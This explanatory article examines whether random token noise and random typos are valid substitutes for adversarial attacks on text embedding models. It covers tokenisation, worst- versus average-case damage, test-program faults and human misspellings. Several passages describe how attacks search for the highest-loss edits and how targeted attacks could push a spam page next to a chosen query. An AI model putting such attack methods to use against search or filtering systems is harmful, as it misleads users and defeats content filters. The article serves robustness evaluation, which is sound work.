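# Random token noise and random typos as substitutes for adversarial attacks on text encoders

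## What is random noise supposed to stand in for?

A text encoder, or embedding model, is a neural network that maps a passage of text to one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Search engines use these vectors to find documents that match a query, and other programs use them to group texts by topic or classify them. The text that reaches an encoder is often damaged, either accidentally, as when users mistype or scanning software misreads a letter, or deliberately, as when a spammer respells a word to get it past a filter.

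A common test corrupts text at random and measures how much the encoder's output changes. Testers either add random typos or replace some token IDs (the integers that software converts text into before the network processes it) with random ones. This gives a rough measure of how accidental errors affect the encoder. Testers often also treat the result as evidence about adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for the change that does the most harm or that produces an output the attacker wants. Whether this is justified depends partly on how an encoder works and partly on what "stand-in" means.

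### From a sentence to a vector

Before the small public encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 processes the sentence "The clinic reopened Monday", a tokeniser splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Common words usually have their own entries, and the tokeniser builds rarer words from fragments, so the split might be "the", "clinic", "reopen", "ed", "monday". It then replaces each piece with its token ID. With invented numbers, the sentence becomes 12, 8045, 2210, 31, 977, with a special marker at each end. The IDs are only labels, so entry 8046 may have nothing to do with clinics.

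The encoder looks up each ID in an embedding table, which holds one row of 384 learned numbers for every vocabulary entry, and adds information about the token's position. Six transformer layers then process the rows. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the row at every position with a weighted mixture of the rows at all positions, so "reopened" gets a different vector beside "clinic" than beside "wound", and one altered token can affect every position in the sentence.

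The encoder ends with one vector per token and reduces them to a single vector in a step called pooling. Some encoders average the token vectors, while others keep only the vector for the marker at the start of the text.

To compare two texts, a program usually computes the cosine similarity of their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the directions of the vectors, not on their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

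Most current encoders learn these vectors by contrastive training. This uses pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, and adjusts the network's weights to move the vectors of each pair closer together and the vectors of unrelated texts farther apart.

Random token replacement happens after tokenisation. The tester swaps a token ID, such as 8045, for one drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, which gives the encoder a sequence that ordinary writing would rarely produce. Random typos are added before tokenisation, so the tokeniser then splits the misspelt word, often into several unrelated fragments.

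### How testers score an encoder

The most direct measure of damage is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the clean and altered text. It does not show whether the change matters to anybody, so testers also score the encoder on tasks. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) tests nine contrastively trained encoders on several tasks under rising levels of random noise. Its main score is the Spearman correlation on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. This correlation compares the encoder's ranking of the pairs with the human ranking. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

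For classification, Tao and colleagues averaged the vectors of the news articles in each category and assigned every article to the category with the nearest average. Accuracy is the share of articles assigned correctly.

Search needs other scores, such as recall at 10, which is the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first ten results. Another score, nDCG@10, also takes their order into account. A relevant document at rank i contributes 1/log₂(i + 1), and the tester divides the total by the highest total any ordering could reach. If a query has one relevant document, nDCG@10 is 1 if that document comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third and 0 if it falls out of the top ten. An edit that moves this document from first place to third therefore halves nDCG@10 but does not change recall at 10.

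### Average-case and worst-case damage

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the encoder, and which changes the attacker may make, called the edit budget. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a paper on the text encoder of the image-and-text model CLIP, divides attacks on text into token-level and character-level ones. In both, the altered sentence must stay within a small Levenshtein distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions separating two texts) of the original. Token-level attacks usually also require each replacement to be close to the original token in the embedding space, to preserve the meaning. A token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary will rarely meet this requirement.

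Now fix a text x, the set B(x) of all altered texts that the budget allows, and a loss L that measures the harm, such as 1 minus the cosine similarity to the clean vector. Two quantities follow:

- Average-case damage is the expected loss, E[L(x′)], when x′ is a random draw from B(x).
- Worst-case damage is the largest loss, max L(x′), over every x′ in B(x).

If the budget allows four possible edits with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and each is equally likely, the average-case damage is 0.3 and the worst-case damage is 0.8. Average-case damage can never exceed worst-case damage, and the two are equal only if practically every draw does the maximum harm. The worst case depends only on which edits the budget allows, but the average also depends on how the tester draws them, so typos from neighbouring keys and typos from the whole alphabet give different averages.

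The inequality holds only when both quantities refer to the same set of allowed edits. A noise test that replaces 30 percent of the tokens may well do more damage than an attacker who may change only two, and the comparison then doesn't measure the value of searching. The inequality also holds for each text separately. A study of attacks searches for the most harmful edit to each text, then averages the results over a dataset.

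Theorists also distinguish worst-case from average-case damage. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) defines the attacker's aim as finding the points in a neighbourhood of the input that produce the worst prediction. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) starts with an adversary who searches the whole set of perturbations, then weakens it to a "lazy adversary" who only fixes a probability distribution over them. The classifier's loss is then the fraction of perturbations that cause an error. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) counts a failure only when that fraction exceeds a set tolerance. The difference between average-case and worst-case damage is clearest when each prediction is simply right or wrong. If one permitted edit in 10,000 causes an error, and all are equally likely, the average-case damage is 0.0001 and the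 worst-case damage is 1.

Finding the maximum damage by trying every possible change is usually infeasible. In the five-token clinic sentence, replacing any two tokens with entries from a vocabulary of 30,000 gives about nine billion possibilities. An attack searches only some of the possibilities, so the damage it does is a lower bound on the worst case, and a better attack may do more.

An attack selects edits by their effect, even if the candidates are random. The method in *Robustness in Both Domains* picks six positions at random, inserts a space at each in turn, and keeps the position where the loss is highest. It then tries six random characters there and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. Selecting by loss makes this an attack, whereas a noise test would make one random edit and keep it regardless of the loss.

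### Four meanings of "valid stand-in"

Someone who calls random noise a valid stand-in for an attack may be making any of four claims:

1. The damage under noise gives an estimate of the worst-case damage. An encoder that loses two points under random typos would lose about two points, or some known multiple of two, under attack.
2. Noise ranks encoders as attacks would rank them, so a buyer who picks the model that copes best with noise also gets the one that is hardest to attack.
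3. An encoder that fails under noise is vulnerable to attack.
4. An encoder that passes a noise test is safe from attack.

These claims need different evidence, and some can hold while others fail. If attacks did exactly five times the damage of noise on every encoder, noise tests would rank the encoders correctly but greatly understate the damage an attacker could do. If a random edit within the attacker's budget breaks an encoder, an attacker could break it too by making the same edit. Passing a noise test is much weaker evidence about attacks, because the test covers only a sample of the possible edits and an attacker can search the rest for one that works.

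The attacker's goal complicates all four. An untargeted attack only has to push the vector away from its clean position, which random noise also does to some extent. A targeted attack has to move the vector to a chosen place, for example next to the query for which a spam page should appear. A test that records only how far vectors drift does not measure the chance of reaching that place.

### Why testers reach for noise

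Random noise is easy to generate. QSTN, a Python library with functions for altering prompts, implements random character replacement as a short loop that replaces each letter, with a set probability, with a random one. The function never runs the model and requires no information about it.

The attack in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of language models, computes the gradient of the loss at each position it may change to estimate which replacements would raise the loss most. It then shortlists 50 vocabulary tokens for that position and tests them on the model. For a text of 200 tokens and a budget of 5 percent, that comes to ten gradient computations and about 500 candidate texts, whereas the random version needs one altered text. Computing the gradient also requires access to the model's weights, which companies that sell embeddings as an online service do not normally give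 customers.

Averages over random edits are also stable. Tao and colleagues averaged each of their curves over more than 1,000 inputs and found that a new random seed shifted the aggregate by less than 0.3 percent. This stability is useful to a tester who needs a repeatable number, but it gives no information about the largest effect an edit can have.

### Noise tests in use, and what their makers claim

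ValidMind's model-validation software includes a random-noise test for embedding models, *StabilityAnalysisRandomNoise*, which swaps adjacent words in the input, adds typos, deletes words and inserts random ones. A probability parameter sets how often it makes these edits. According to the documentation, the test is easy to implement, but its pseudo-random edits may not match real-world errors. ValidMind does not claim there that the test replaces an adversarial attack, though in an earlier version of the page it warned that real noise could lean towards "certain types of errors or malware injections".

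A more general stability test from ValidMind compares the vectors of the original and altered texts, and the model passes if their mean cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, 0.7 by default. The test also computes the minimum, and the documentation describes an unexpectedly low one as a warning sign, but the minimum doesn't affect whether the model passes. If 99 texts out of 100 keep a similarity of 0.95 and one falls to 0.10, the mean is 0.94 and the model passes.

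*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of training neural networks using a corrupted set of web text. Before tokenisation, the researchers swapped, dropped and inserted letters and substituted neighbouring keys, at five levels of severity. The main part of the paper calls these edits "typo attacks", but the appendix describes the result as a fixed benchmark "rather than an adaptive attack that is re-optimized for each model". A fixed benchmark suits the comparison because every model gets the same damaged text, while an attack would produce a different text for each. The models in that experiment are GPT-2-style language models scored on how well they predict the next token, so the results do not apply to encoders.

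Loose uses of "adversarial" are easy to find in work on text encoders. *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested five commercial embedding models on search with an "adversarially augmented corpus" containing 18 altered versions of each document. Six come from shuffling the sentences, shuffling the words, toggling negations, deleting every tenth character, capitalising a quarter of the characters at random, and replacing letters with digits. The rest come from inserting filler text or cutting passages out. None of these steps uses the model under test, and several are not random. The best model scored 0.457, and Goel and colleagues write that it keeps 45.7 percent of its effectiveness under "adversarial noise".

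That figure is the harmonic mean of the share of nDCG@10 that remains after each alteration. A harmonic mean gives extra weight to the worst results, but the alterations come from a fixed list, so this is still far from a search for the most harmful edit. Some of the loss may not be a fault, because toggling a document's negations changes its meaning, and a good encoder should then move its vector. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, describe the same benchmark more plainly, as a test of "controlled perturbations and noise injections".

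Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023), in *SenTest*, go furthest. They fine-tuned two sentence encoders as classifiers and tested them with random typos from neighbouring keys, random synonym replacement, and random shuffling of the words in a text, all of which they call adversarial attacks. They describe the shuffle as a "worst-case analysis" and the loss of accuracy under it as an "upper bound", arguing that any lesser shuffling must do less harm. This is a version of the claim that noise measures the size of the worst case, and the experiment does not support it. A ten-word question, the average length in one of their datasets, has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and a random shuffle picks one regardless of how much harm it does.

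The damage from shuffling, the supposed worst case, is also not an upper limit on the damage from other kinds of edit. On a dataset of tweets that people had labelled by emotion, shuffling lowered the accuracy of one encoder, MPNet, from 0.933 to 0.818, while synonym replacement lowered it to 0.787 and typos to 0.755. The experiments of Chavan and colleagues do give evidence that these classifiers are fragile, which is the claim that failure under noise can support.

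People who build attacks tend to use random edits differently, as a baseline for judging the attacks. The baseline in *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) visits positions in random order and picks replacement tokens at random. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) gives a reason to expect attacks to do more damage than random edits. Defences built on random noise assume that every word is equally likely to change, whereas attackers target the words that most influence the prediction. *How Perturbations Propagate*, which also measures the effect of ordinary typos and synonyms, warns that such changes "need not approximate a worst-case input change". For every substitution its attack accepts, it makes a second one at the same position with a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Because this matched random control keeps the position and type of edit the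 same, any difference in damage comes from the choice of token.

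## What does the encoder receive when token IDs are replaced at random?

In random token replacement, the tester edits the list of token IDs directly, so the encoder may receive a list that no typed text could produce.

### The procedure

The usual version has five steps:

1. Run the tokeniser on the clean text and keep the list of IDs.
2. Go through the positions and select each with probability p, independently of the others.
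3. At every selected position, write an ID drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, so that all entries are equally likely.
4. Run the encoder on the clean list and on the altered list.
5. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, or score the altered texts on a task.

*How Perturbations Propagate* applies the same corruption to language models. Replacing tokens never changes their number, so the seventh token of the altered list still corresponds to the seventh token of the clean one. Typos usually break this correspondence.

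BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the ancestor of many current text encoders. Its lower-case English version has 30,522 vocabulary entries and marks pieces that continue a word with "##". The clinic sentence might become "the", "clinic", "reopen", "##ed", "monday". At each selected position, each entry has a 1 in 30,522 chance of being the replacement.

With p = 0.2, the tester replaces one of the five tokens on average. The chance of replacing none is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so about a third of the copies are identical to the original and have a similarity of exactly 1. In a set of short texts, these copies raise the average similarity. A tester can avoid this by replacing a fixed number of tokens in each text. The problem disappears in long passages. With 200 tokens and the same p, the tester usually replaces between 29 and 51 of them.

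### What a uniform draw picks

The mixture of entries in the vocabulary determines what the encoder receives. Luisto (2024), in *A study on the embedding spaces of the BERT language model*, went through the vocabulary of BERT's cased version, which distinguishes capitals and has 28,996 entries. His listing gives these chances for a single draw:

| Kind of entry | Entries | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|
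| Special tokens | 5 | 0.02% |
| Unused placeholders | 101 | 0.35% |
| Single characters | 997 | 3.4% |
| Continuation pieces ("##") | about 6,400 | about 22% |
| Whole words and word beginnings | about 21,500 | about 74% |

The special tokens are [CLS] at the start of a text, [SEP] at the end of a segment, [PAD] for padding, [UNK] for an unknown word and [MASK] for a hidden one. The placeholders are empty slots that developers can fill with their own terms.

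The lower-case vocabulary has many more placeholders. Of its 30,522 entries, 999 are reserved, including 994 placeholders, so 3.3 percent of draws land on a reserved entry. If a tester replaces 60 tokens in a 200-token passage, about two of the new tokens will be reserved entries. About 13 will be continuation pieces, if their share is close to that in the cased vocabulary.

Continuation pieces are also common in ordinary writing. *Multilingual is not enough* (2019) found that BERT's tokeniser produces fewer than 1.2 pieces per word on English Wikipedia, so fewer than one piece in six continues a word. The main difference is that a continuation piece in ordinary text follows the beginning of its own word, whereas a random one follows whatever token precedes it. Token frequency also differs, since a uniform draw picks "the" no more often than a rare surname.

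The mismatch is larger for multilingual encoders. According to *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019), continuation pieces make up 36.5 percent of the 119,547 entries in multilingual BERT's vocabulary but only 13.1 percent of the pieces in running English text. About 78 percent of the entries are in the Latin alphabet, so roughly one draw in five puts a non-Latin piece, such as a Cyrillic, Chinese or Arabic one, into an English sentence. The same p therefore corrupts the input more for this model than for English BERT, and a comparison of the two at equal p partly reflects the difference between their vocabularies.

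### The round-trip test

To check whether typed text could have produced an altered list of token IDs, a tester can decode the IDs to text, tokenise that text again, and compare the new IDs with the altered ones. If they differ, neither a typist nor an attacker limited to text input can send the altered list to the encoder.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* defines the tokeniser as an encoding function τ, from text to tokens, and a decoding function κ, from tokens to text, with κ(τ(x)) = x for every text x. If some text x produces the altered list v, so that v = τ(x), then decoding v gives x, and tokenising x gives v again. An altered list v therefore comes from a text exactly when decoding v and tokenising the result returns v, in which case that text is κ(v).

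Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* describes the rule by which BERT's tokeniser splits a word: it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the rest. Some replacements in the clinic sentence show what follows from this rule:

- "clinic" becomes "glacier". The text is now "the glacier reopened monday", which gives the same IDs when tokenised again. The list passes.
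- "clinic" becomes "##ology". The first two tokens decode to "theology", which has its own entry, so the tokeniser returns one token where the altered list had two. The list fails.
- "reopen" becomes "play". The next token is still "##ed", and the pair decodes to "played", which also has its own entry. The list fails even though the tester drew an ordinary word.
- "clinic" becomes an unused placeholder. This decodes to a label in square brackets, and the tokeniser splits the label into brackets and fragments. The list fails.

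BERT's tokeniser also cleans the text before splitting it. Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer* lists the steps, which include removing control characters, putting every punctuation mark in its own token and, for lower-case models, stripping accents. Decoding therefore returns the cleaned text, not the original. The test still works as long as the cleaned text gives the same IDs.

Text with an unfamiliar symbol can produce the unknown token, [UNK], which decodes to those five characters. The tokeniser turns them back into the special token only if a setting is on, and in Keras' *BertTokenizer* it is off by default. With the setting off, a list of token IDs that real text can produce fails the test of decoding and re-encoding.

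An attacker who can submit token IDs directly can use lists that change when decoded to text and tokenised again. Other attackers can only submit text, so these lists fall outside their edit budget. A tester who wants evidence about text attacks should discard these lists, or at least report their results separately.

The unusual split alone may cause some of the damage from such lists. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* split texts in ways the tokeniser would not, without changing any characters. The accuracy of Llama-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, fell by 29.8 percent. The larger Llama-8b, given ten worked examples before each question, lost 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points on six general question sets and 11.5 points on a set about the letters inside words. These are language models, not text encoders, but the results show that an unusual token sequence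 can lower accuracy even when the text is unchanged.

### Entries that training hardly touched

Every row of the embedding table starts with random numbers, and training adjusts a row mainly when its token occurs in the training text. A token that almost never occurs keeps a nearly random row. The rest of the network has rarely received that row during training, so the encoder's output for that token may be erratic and reveals little about how the encoder handles words people write.

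*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed how to find under-trained tokens automatically from the norm, or length, of each row in the embedding table. An under-trained row keeps roughly its starting norm, or shrinks if training steadily pulls weights towards zero.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, applied the same signal to four open language models. Developers often add spare rows to round up the size of the table. No token uses these rows, so their norms show what an untrained row looks like. In Qwen3.8-27B, the 243 spare rows have a median norm of 0.23, against 0.93 for ordinary tokens. Of the 256 tokens that stand for single bytes, the only ones still at their starting norms in all four models were the 13 for byte values that cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text.

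A tester could use this method to remove untrained entries before drawing replacement IDs, but the norm is a rough guide. Zhang and colleagues found that the norm rises with a token's frequency only up to a point, and that this point differs between models. They also studied only the byte tokens, so their results do not show how many other entries in these vocabularies are untrained.

A uniform draw is as likely to pick a token that text never produces as any other token. BERT's placeholders are obvious examples, and multilingual BERT has less obvious ones. Its vocabulary contains 9,997 single characters, each in two forms, one that starts a word and one, marked "##", that continues it. The tokeniser puts spaces around every Chinese character, so a Chinese character never continues a word and text never produces its "##" form.

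### When a moved vector is correct

Suppose a customer writes "I want a refund for this order" and random replacement turns "refund" into "glacier". The new sentence is no longer a refund request, so a good encoder should give it a different vector. A test that counts every drop in cosine similarity as damage would penalize the encoder for making this distinction. The same test would give a perfect robustness score to a useless encoder that maps every text to the same vector.

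The objection is weaker for long texts and broad tasks. If the tester replaces 5 percent of the tokens in a football report, a reader can still tell that it is about sport, so a classifier that now labels it business has made a real mistake. In a three-word search query, one replacement may remove the only word that identified the right document. No encoder could recover that word, so the fall in nDCG@10 then measures lost information. STS-B has a similar problem, because people rated the original sentences and might rate the altered ones differently.

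Comparing random replacements with replacements that keep the meaning helps separate the effect of changing the tokens from the effect of losing the meaning. *How Perturbations Propagate* tests GPT-2 with both kinds and measures negative log-likelihood, which rises as a text becomes harder for the model to predict. The score was 3.92 on clean text. At a replacement rate of 30 percent, it rose to 8.57 with random tokens, 7.38 with random words and 5.43 with synonyms. The rise with synonyms was about a third of the rise with random tokens.

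This does not mean that two thirds of the damage comes from changed meaning, because the score includes the difficulty of predicting the inserted tokens, and a random token is almost by definition hard to predict. The synonym test also replaces whole words, while the token test may replace fragments. A fairer comparison for an encoder would put a synonym and a random word at the same position and measure how far each moves the vector. Movement caused by the synonym is much better evidence of a fault than movement caused by the random word.

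Most random replacements change the meaning of the text, so an attacker who has to preserve that meaning could not use them. Random replacements can therefore do more damage on average than such an attacker could do at worst.

### Random tokens in BERT's own training

BERT may be unusually tolerant of this noise because its training included something similar. In masked language modelling, the training program selects 15 percent of the tokens in a text, and the model has to predict the originals. According to Luisto, the program replaces 80 percent of the selected tokens with [MASK], replaces 10 percent with random tokens, and leaves 10 percent unchanged.

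Random tokens therefore make up 0.15 × 0.10, or 1.5 percent, of the training input, which is about eight tokens in a passage of 512. Nothing marks them as random, so the model can predict the original tokens only by using the context. An encoder trained to correct tokens this way might well produce a fairly stable vector when a few tokens are wrong. If the draws cover the whole vocabulary, even the placeholders receive some training, though only as random replacements.

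The effect may not be large, however. Noise tests often replace 5 to 50 percent of the tokens, far more than the 1.5 percent replaced in pretraining. Pretraining also rewards predicting individual tokens correctly, not producing a stable vector for the whole text. Most text encoders built on BERT are later trained contrastively, usually on clean text, which may weaken the effect.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* pretrained a 50-million-parameter language model on text split into tokens at random, then fine-tuned it on normally split text. The pretraining gave only mild protection against unusual splits. Using random splits in fine-tuning as well gave much more, and fine-tuning this way also protected Llama-1b, which had been pretrained on normal splits. If replaced tokens behave like split tokens, noise in BERT's pretraining would help somewhat, but noise in the final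 stage of training would help more.

*How Perturbations Propagate* cannot settle whether pretraining with random tokens helps an encoder handle this noise, because all six of its models are decoders, which are trained to predict the next token without random replacements. A direct test would be to pretrain two copies of BERT, one with the random tokens and one without, give both the same contrastive training, and compare them under noise. Without that test, a BERT-based encoder that beats a decoder-based one under random token replacement may do so only because its pretraining included such replacements. That would not be a reason to expect it to resist edits that an attacker has chosen.

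### Faults in the test program

Small programming errors can change what the test measures. The most serious is treating [CLS] as an ordinary token that can be replaced. If p is 0.1, the program then overwrites [CLS] in about a tenth of the texts. In those texts, an encoder that represents the whole text by the vector at [CLS] uses the vector from a position that holds a random token. An encoder that averages all its token vectors is probably affected less, because [CLS] is only one of many tokens. A comparison between the two encoders could therefore reflect this error instead of their robustness to noise.

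Padding causes a different error, which makes short texts look far more robust than they are. Programs process texts in batches and fill the shorter ones with [PAD] tokens until all have the same length. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers* notes that attention then ignores these tokens. It does so using a mask that records which positions hold real text. If a 20-token text is padded to 128 positions and the tester replaces ten positions chosen at random from all 128, fewer than two of the changes reach the text on average.

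The opposite error occurs if the program builds the mask after the corruption by checking which IDs differ from [PAD]. Any padding that the tester has overwritten then counts as text. With p = 0.3, the same 20-token text gains about 32 random tokens at its end.

Drawing replacements from the full vocabulary also inserts special tokens into the middle of texts. With 30,522 entries, this happens about once in 6,100 draws, so a test with 60,000 replacements would insert about ten. That is too few to shift the average similarity, but one misplaced [SEP] or [PAD] could produce the lowest score in the test. A tester might mistake that score for a discovery about the encoder.

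The embedding table can also have more rows than there are valid token IDs. ModernBERT, a newer encoder, has 50,368 rows but only 50,280 tokens, as Luisto noted in *ModernBERT's context-free embeddings*. A program that draws IDs from the full range of rows will sometimes pick one of the 88 that correspond to no token. Drawing from an explicit list of permitted IDs, and selecting positions only from the real text and not the markers at both ends, prevents most of these errors.

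### What the test measures well

Random token replacement is a suitable test for faults that occur after tokenisation. Some systems tokenise their documents once and store the IDs, and a damaged file or faulty transfer can change some of them. The corrupted IDs do not pass through the tokeniser again, so sequences that text cannot produce are realistic. It also matters less whether the replacements change the text's meaning, and so whether the encoder is right to move the vector, because the operator wants to know how many IDs can go wrong before search results become useless.

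Drawing replacement IDs uniformly is only one way to model faults that corrupt token IDs. If one bit of a stored ID flips, the ID changes by a power of two, so some vocabulary entries are more likely replacements than others. A program that loads the wrong vocabulary file may change nearly every ID, giving each token the same wrong ID every time. A tester worried about either fault should reproduce it directly.

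The procedure can also show how much a vector depends on a single token. The tester replaces the token at one position, repeats this with perhaps 50 different draws, averages the loss of similarity, and moves on to the next position. For a 20-token text, this takes 1,000 runs of the encoder. Averaging reduces the influence of any odd replacement, so the result mostly reflects the loss of the original token. A large drop in similarity is reasonable at "refund" in a customer's complaint, but at a comma it suggests that the encoder relies on a token it should ignore.

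## How does a typo change the tokens, and do random typos match real ones?

Typos change the text before the tokeniser runs, so the encoder receives only token sequences that typed text can produce. In that respect, they are a more realistic test than random token replacement. However, one wrong letter can change several tokens, and random typos may differ from the ones people make.

### One misspelt word

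BERT's vocabulary has an entry for "information", so the encoder receives the word as a single token. If a user swaps two letters and types "infromation", no entry matches the whole string, so the tokeniser splits it into "in", "##fr", "##oma" and "##tion" (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022, *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*). This new split is called retokenisation.

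The encoder now looks up four rows instead of the one it learned for "information". These rows have little to do with the word's meaning, and every later token in the sentence moves three positions along. The transformer layers can partly make up for this from context, but this sequence of fragments will rarely have appeared in training.

Some typos change the split less. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, give the example of "robustnessd". The tokeniser splits the correct word into "robust" and "##ness", and the stray letter only adds a third piece, "##d". A typo can also produce another real word. If "apple" becomes "apply", one token replaces another, but the encoder now has the wrong word and only the context can reveal the error.

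Zhuang and Zuccon used MS MARCO, a collection of Bing search queries and 8.8 million passages, to measure how common each case is. They put one random typo into each of 6,975 queries, and repeated this ten times with new typos. The clean queries averaged seven tokens. Of the misspelt queries, 77 percent differed from the clean version by two or three tokens, and no typo left the tokens unchanged. The more tokens differed, the further the query's vector moved and the worse the search results became.

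Unusual splits seem to hurt small models most, even when every letter is correct. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave language models school maths problems with every character as a separate token. Qwen3-32B, with about 32 billion parameters, solved 93.0 percent, down from 95.6 percent with normal tokens. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9 to 24.0 percent. These models generate text, so the figures don't carry over directly to encoders. But many text encoders are even smaller than Qwen3-0.6B, and they may well be just as bad at rebuilding words from fragments.

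### Nine encoders under rising noise

The most detailed measurements of retokenisation in text encoders come from Tao and colleagues. Their nine encoders have between 23 million and 335 million parameters. They tested four main kinds of noise at 13 levels, from none to 50 percent:

- Character noise replaces each character, with probability ε, by one drawn uniformly at random.
- Word dropout deletes each word with probability ε.
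- Keyboard typos replace letters with neighbours on the keyboard.
- OCR errors imitate scanning software, for example by reading "rn" as "m".

Token-edit distance measures how much noise changes the tokens. It is the Levenshtein distance between the clean and noisy lists of tokens. At the same noise level ε, character noise causes 4 to 10 times the token-edit distance of word dropout. With the BERT family's tokeniser and 10 percent noise, the distance is 72 percent of the text's length for character noise and 9 percent for word dropout.

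Much of this gap arises because the same ε damages far more words when it applies to characters than when it applies to whole words. With ε at 10 percent, a five-letter word has a 10 percent chance of being dropped but a 41 percent chance of getting at least one wrong letter. The gap is smaller for single edits. One character edit changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for one word deletion.

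The damage to the encoders' output follows the same pattern. The table gives the range across the nine models. For SciFact, a search task with scientific claims as queries, Tao and colleagues added noise only to the queries.

| Measure | Word dropout | Character noise |
|---|---|---|
| STS-B score kept at 10% noise | 87–89% | 51–63% |
| SciFact nDCG@10 kept at 10% noise | 92–97% | 56–77% |
| Decay rate k on STS-B | 1.41–1.57 | 5.68–8.70 |

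The decay rate comes from fitting a curve to each model's scores:

score(ε) / score(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

For all nine encoders A is close to 1, so each keeps roughly e^(−kε) of its score. With k = 1.5 and 30 percent of the words missing, this gives 64 percent, and the measured values are 63 to 65 percent. The fit is less accurate under character noise, where the fitted rates imply that the models keep 42 to 57 percent of their score at 10 percent noise, which is less than they actually kept.

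The nine encoders respond almost identically to missing words but quite differently to wrong characters. Tao and colleagues measure this disagreement as the standard deviation across models divided by the mean, which is 2.2 percent under word dropout and 14.2 percent under character noise. Contrastive training seems to produce the agreement on missing words. Eight encoders with different pretraining had decay rates from 2.1 to 9.7 under word dropout, but after the same short contrastive training their rates were all between 1.41 and 1.57. The training reduced the disagreement under character noise only from 29.7 to 13.0 percent.

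### How much of the damage is retokenisation?

Tao and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to the tokenisers, which split the same misspelt word differently. Among models that share a tokeniser, disagreement under character noise falls from 14.2 percent to between 5.6 and 8.6 percent.

They also varied how much the noise disturbs the tokens, keeping the share of corrupted characters fixed but corrupting them in unbroken blocks of length g. Longer blocks concentrate the same number of errors in fewer words. As g rose from 1 to 12, the token-edit distance per token dropped from 0.73 to 0.36, and the disagreement between models dropped from 14.3 to 5.6 percent. This supports the explanation, but the number of damaged words also fell, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the new splits.

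CANINE allows a more direct check because it reads each character as its own token instead of using subwords. A wrong character therefore changes exactly one token and cannot cause a new split. Tao and colleagues gave CANINE and three ordinary encoders the same contrastive training. At 10 percent character noise, CANINE kept 70 percent of its STS-B score, while the others kept 49 to 55 percent, with a mean of 53. Under word dropout, all four kept 85 to 90 percent. Retokenisation therefore probably explains a good part of the damage to the ordinary encoders, but CANINE still lost 30 percent without it. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a word with enough wrong letters is unreadable to anyone.

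The number of changed tokens predicts much of the damage, but not all of it. At the same token-edit distance, editing whole words moves the vector about three times as far as editing characters, because deleting a word removes its meaning, while misspelling it often leaves useful fragments. The score of gtr-t5-base also decays more slowly than those of the other eight encoders, even though character noise changes its tokens more than those of the BERT-family models. Its token-edit distance is 86 percent of the text's length, against 72 percent for theirs.

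Training on noisy text also helps. Tao and colleagues trained two copies of BERT contrastively, and for one copy they replaced half of the training pairs with pairs of a clean text and its character-noised version. That copy had a decay rate of 6.2, compared with 8.4 for the other, and kept 59 percent of its score at 10 percent noise, compared with 52 percent. It scored slightly lower on clean text. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise lowered the decay rate to 5.8. Both gains were measured on random character noise, which was also used in training, so they do not show that the models would handle human misspellings better.

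### How people misspell

A uniform random substitution is as likely to turn the "e" in "the" into a "q" as into an "r". Simulated keyboard typos are more plausible because they use neighbouring keys, but they model only slips of the finger, not the errors people make when they don't know how to spell a word.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared human and synthetic errors on systems that translate French, German and Czech into English. For human errors, they built a table of words and their known misspellings from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history and in essays by language learners. They then replaced every word in the test text that had an entry with a misspelling from the table. For synthetic errors, they scrambled letters or put one keyboard typo into each word.

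The results for one French system, which builds each word's representation from its characters, are typical. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human misspellings | 28.8 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
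| Both, plus scrambled words | 37.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on keyboard typos almost solved the problem of keyboard typos but did not help with human misspellings, and training on human misspellings did not help with keyboard typos. A model can therefore score well on one kind of error and terribly on the other. The keyboard typos changed every word, while the human misspellings replaced only about 41 percent of the words, so the first row does not show that keyboard typos are worse than human ones.

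Belinkov and Bisk also examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. They attributed 34 percent to the sound of the word ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and 32 percent to missing letters ("erfaren" for "erfahren"), two kinds of error that their synthetic noise did not include.

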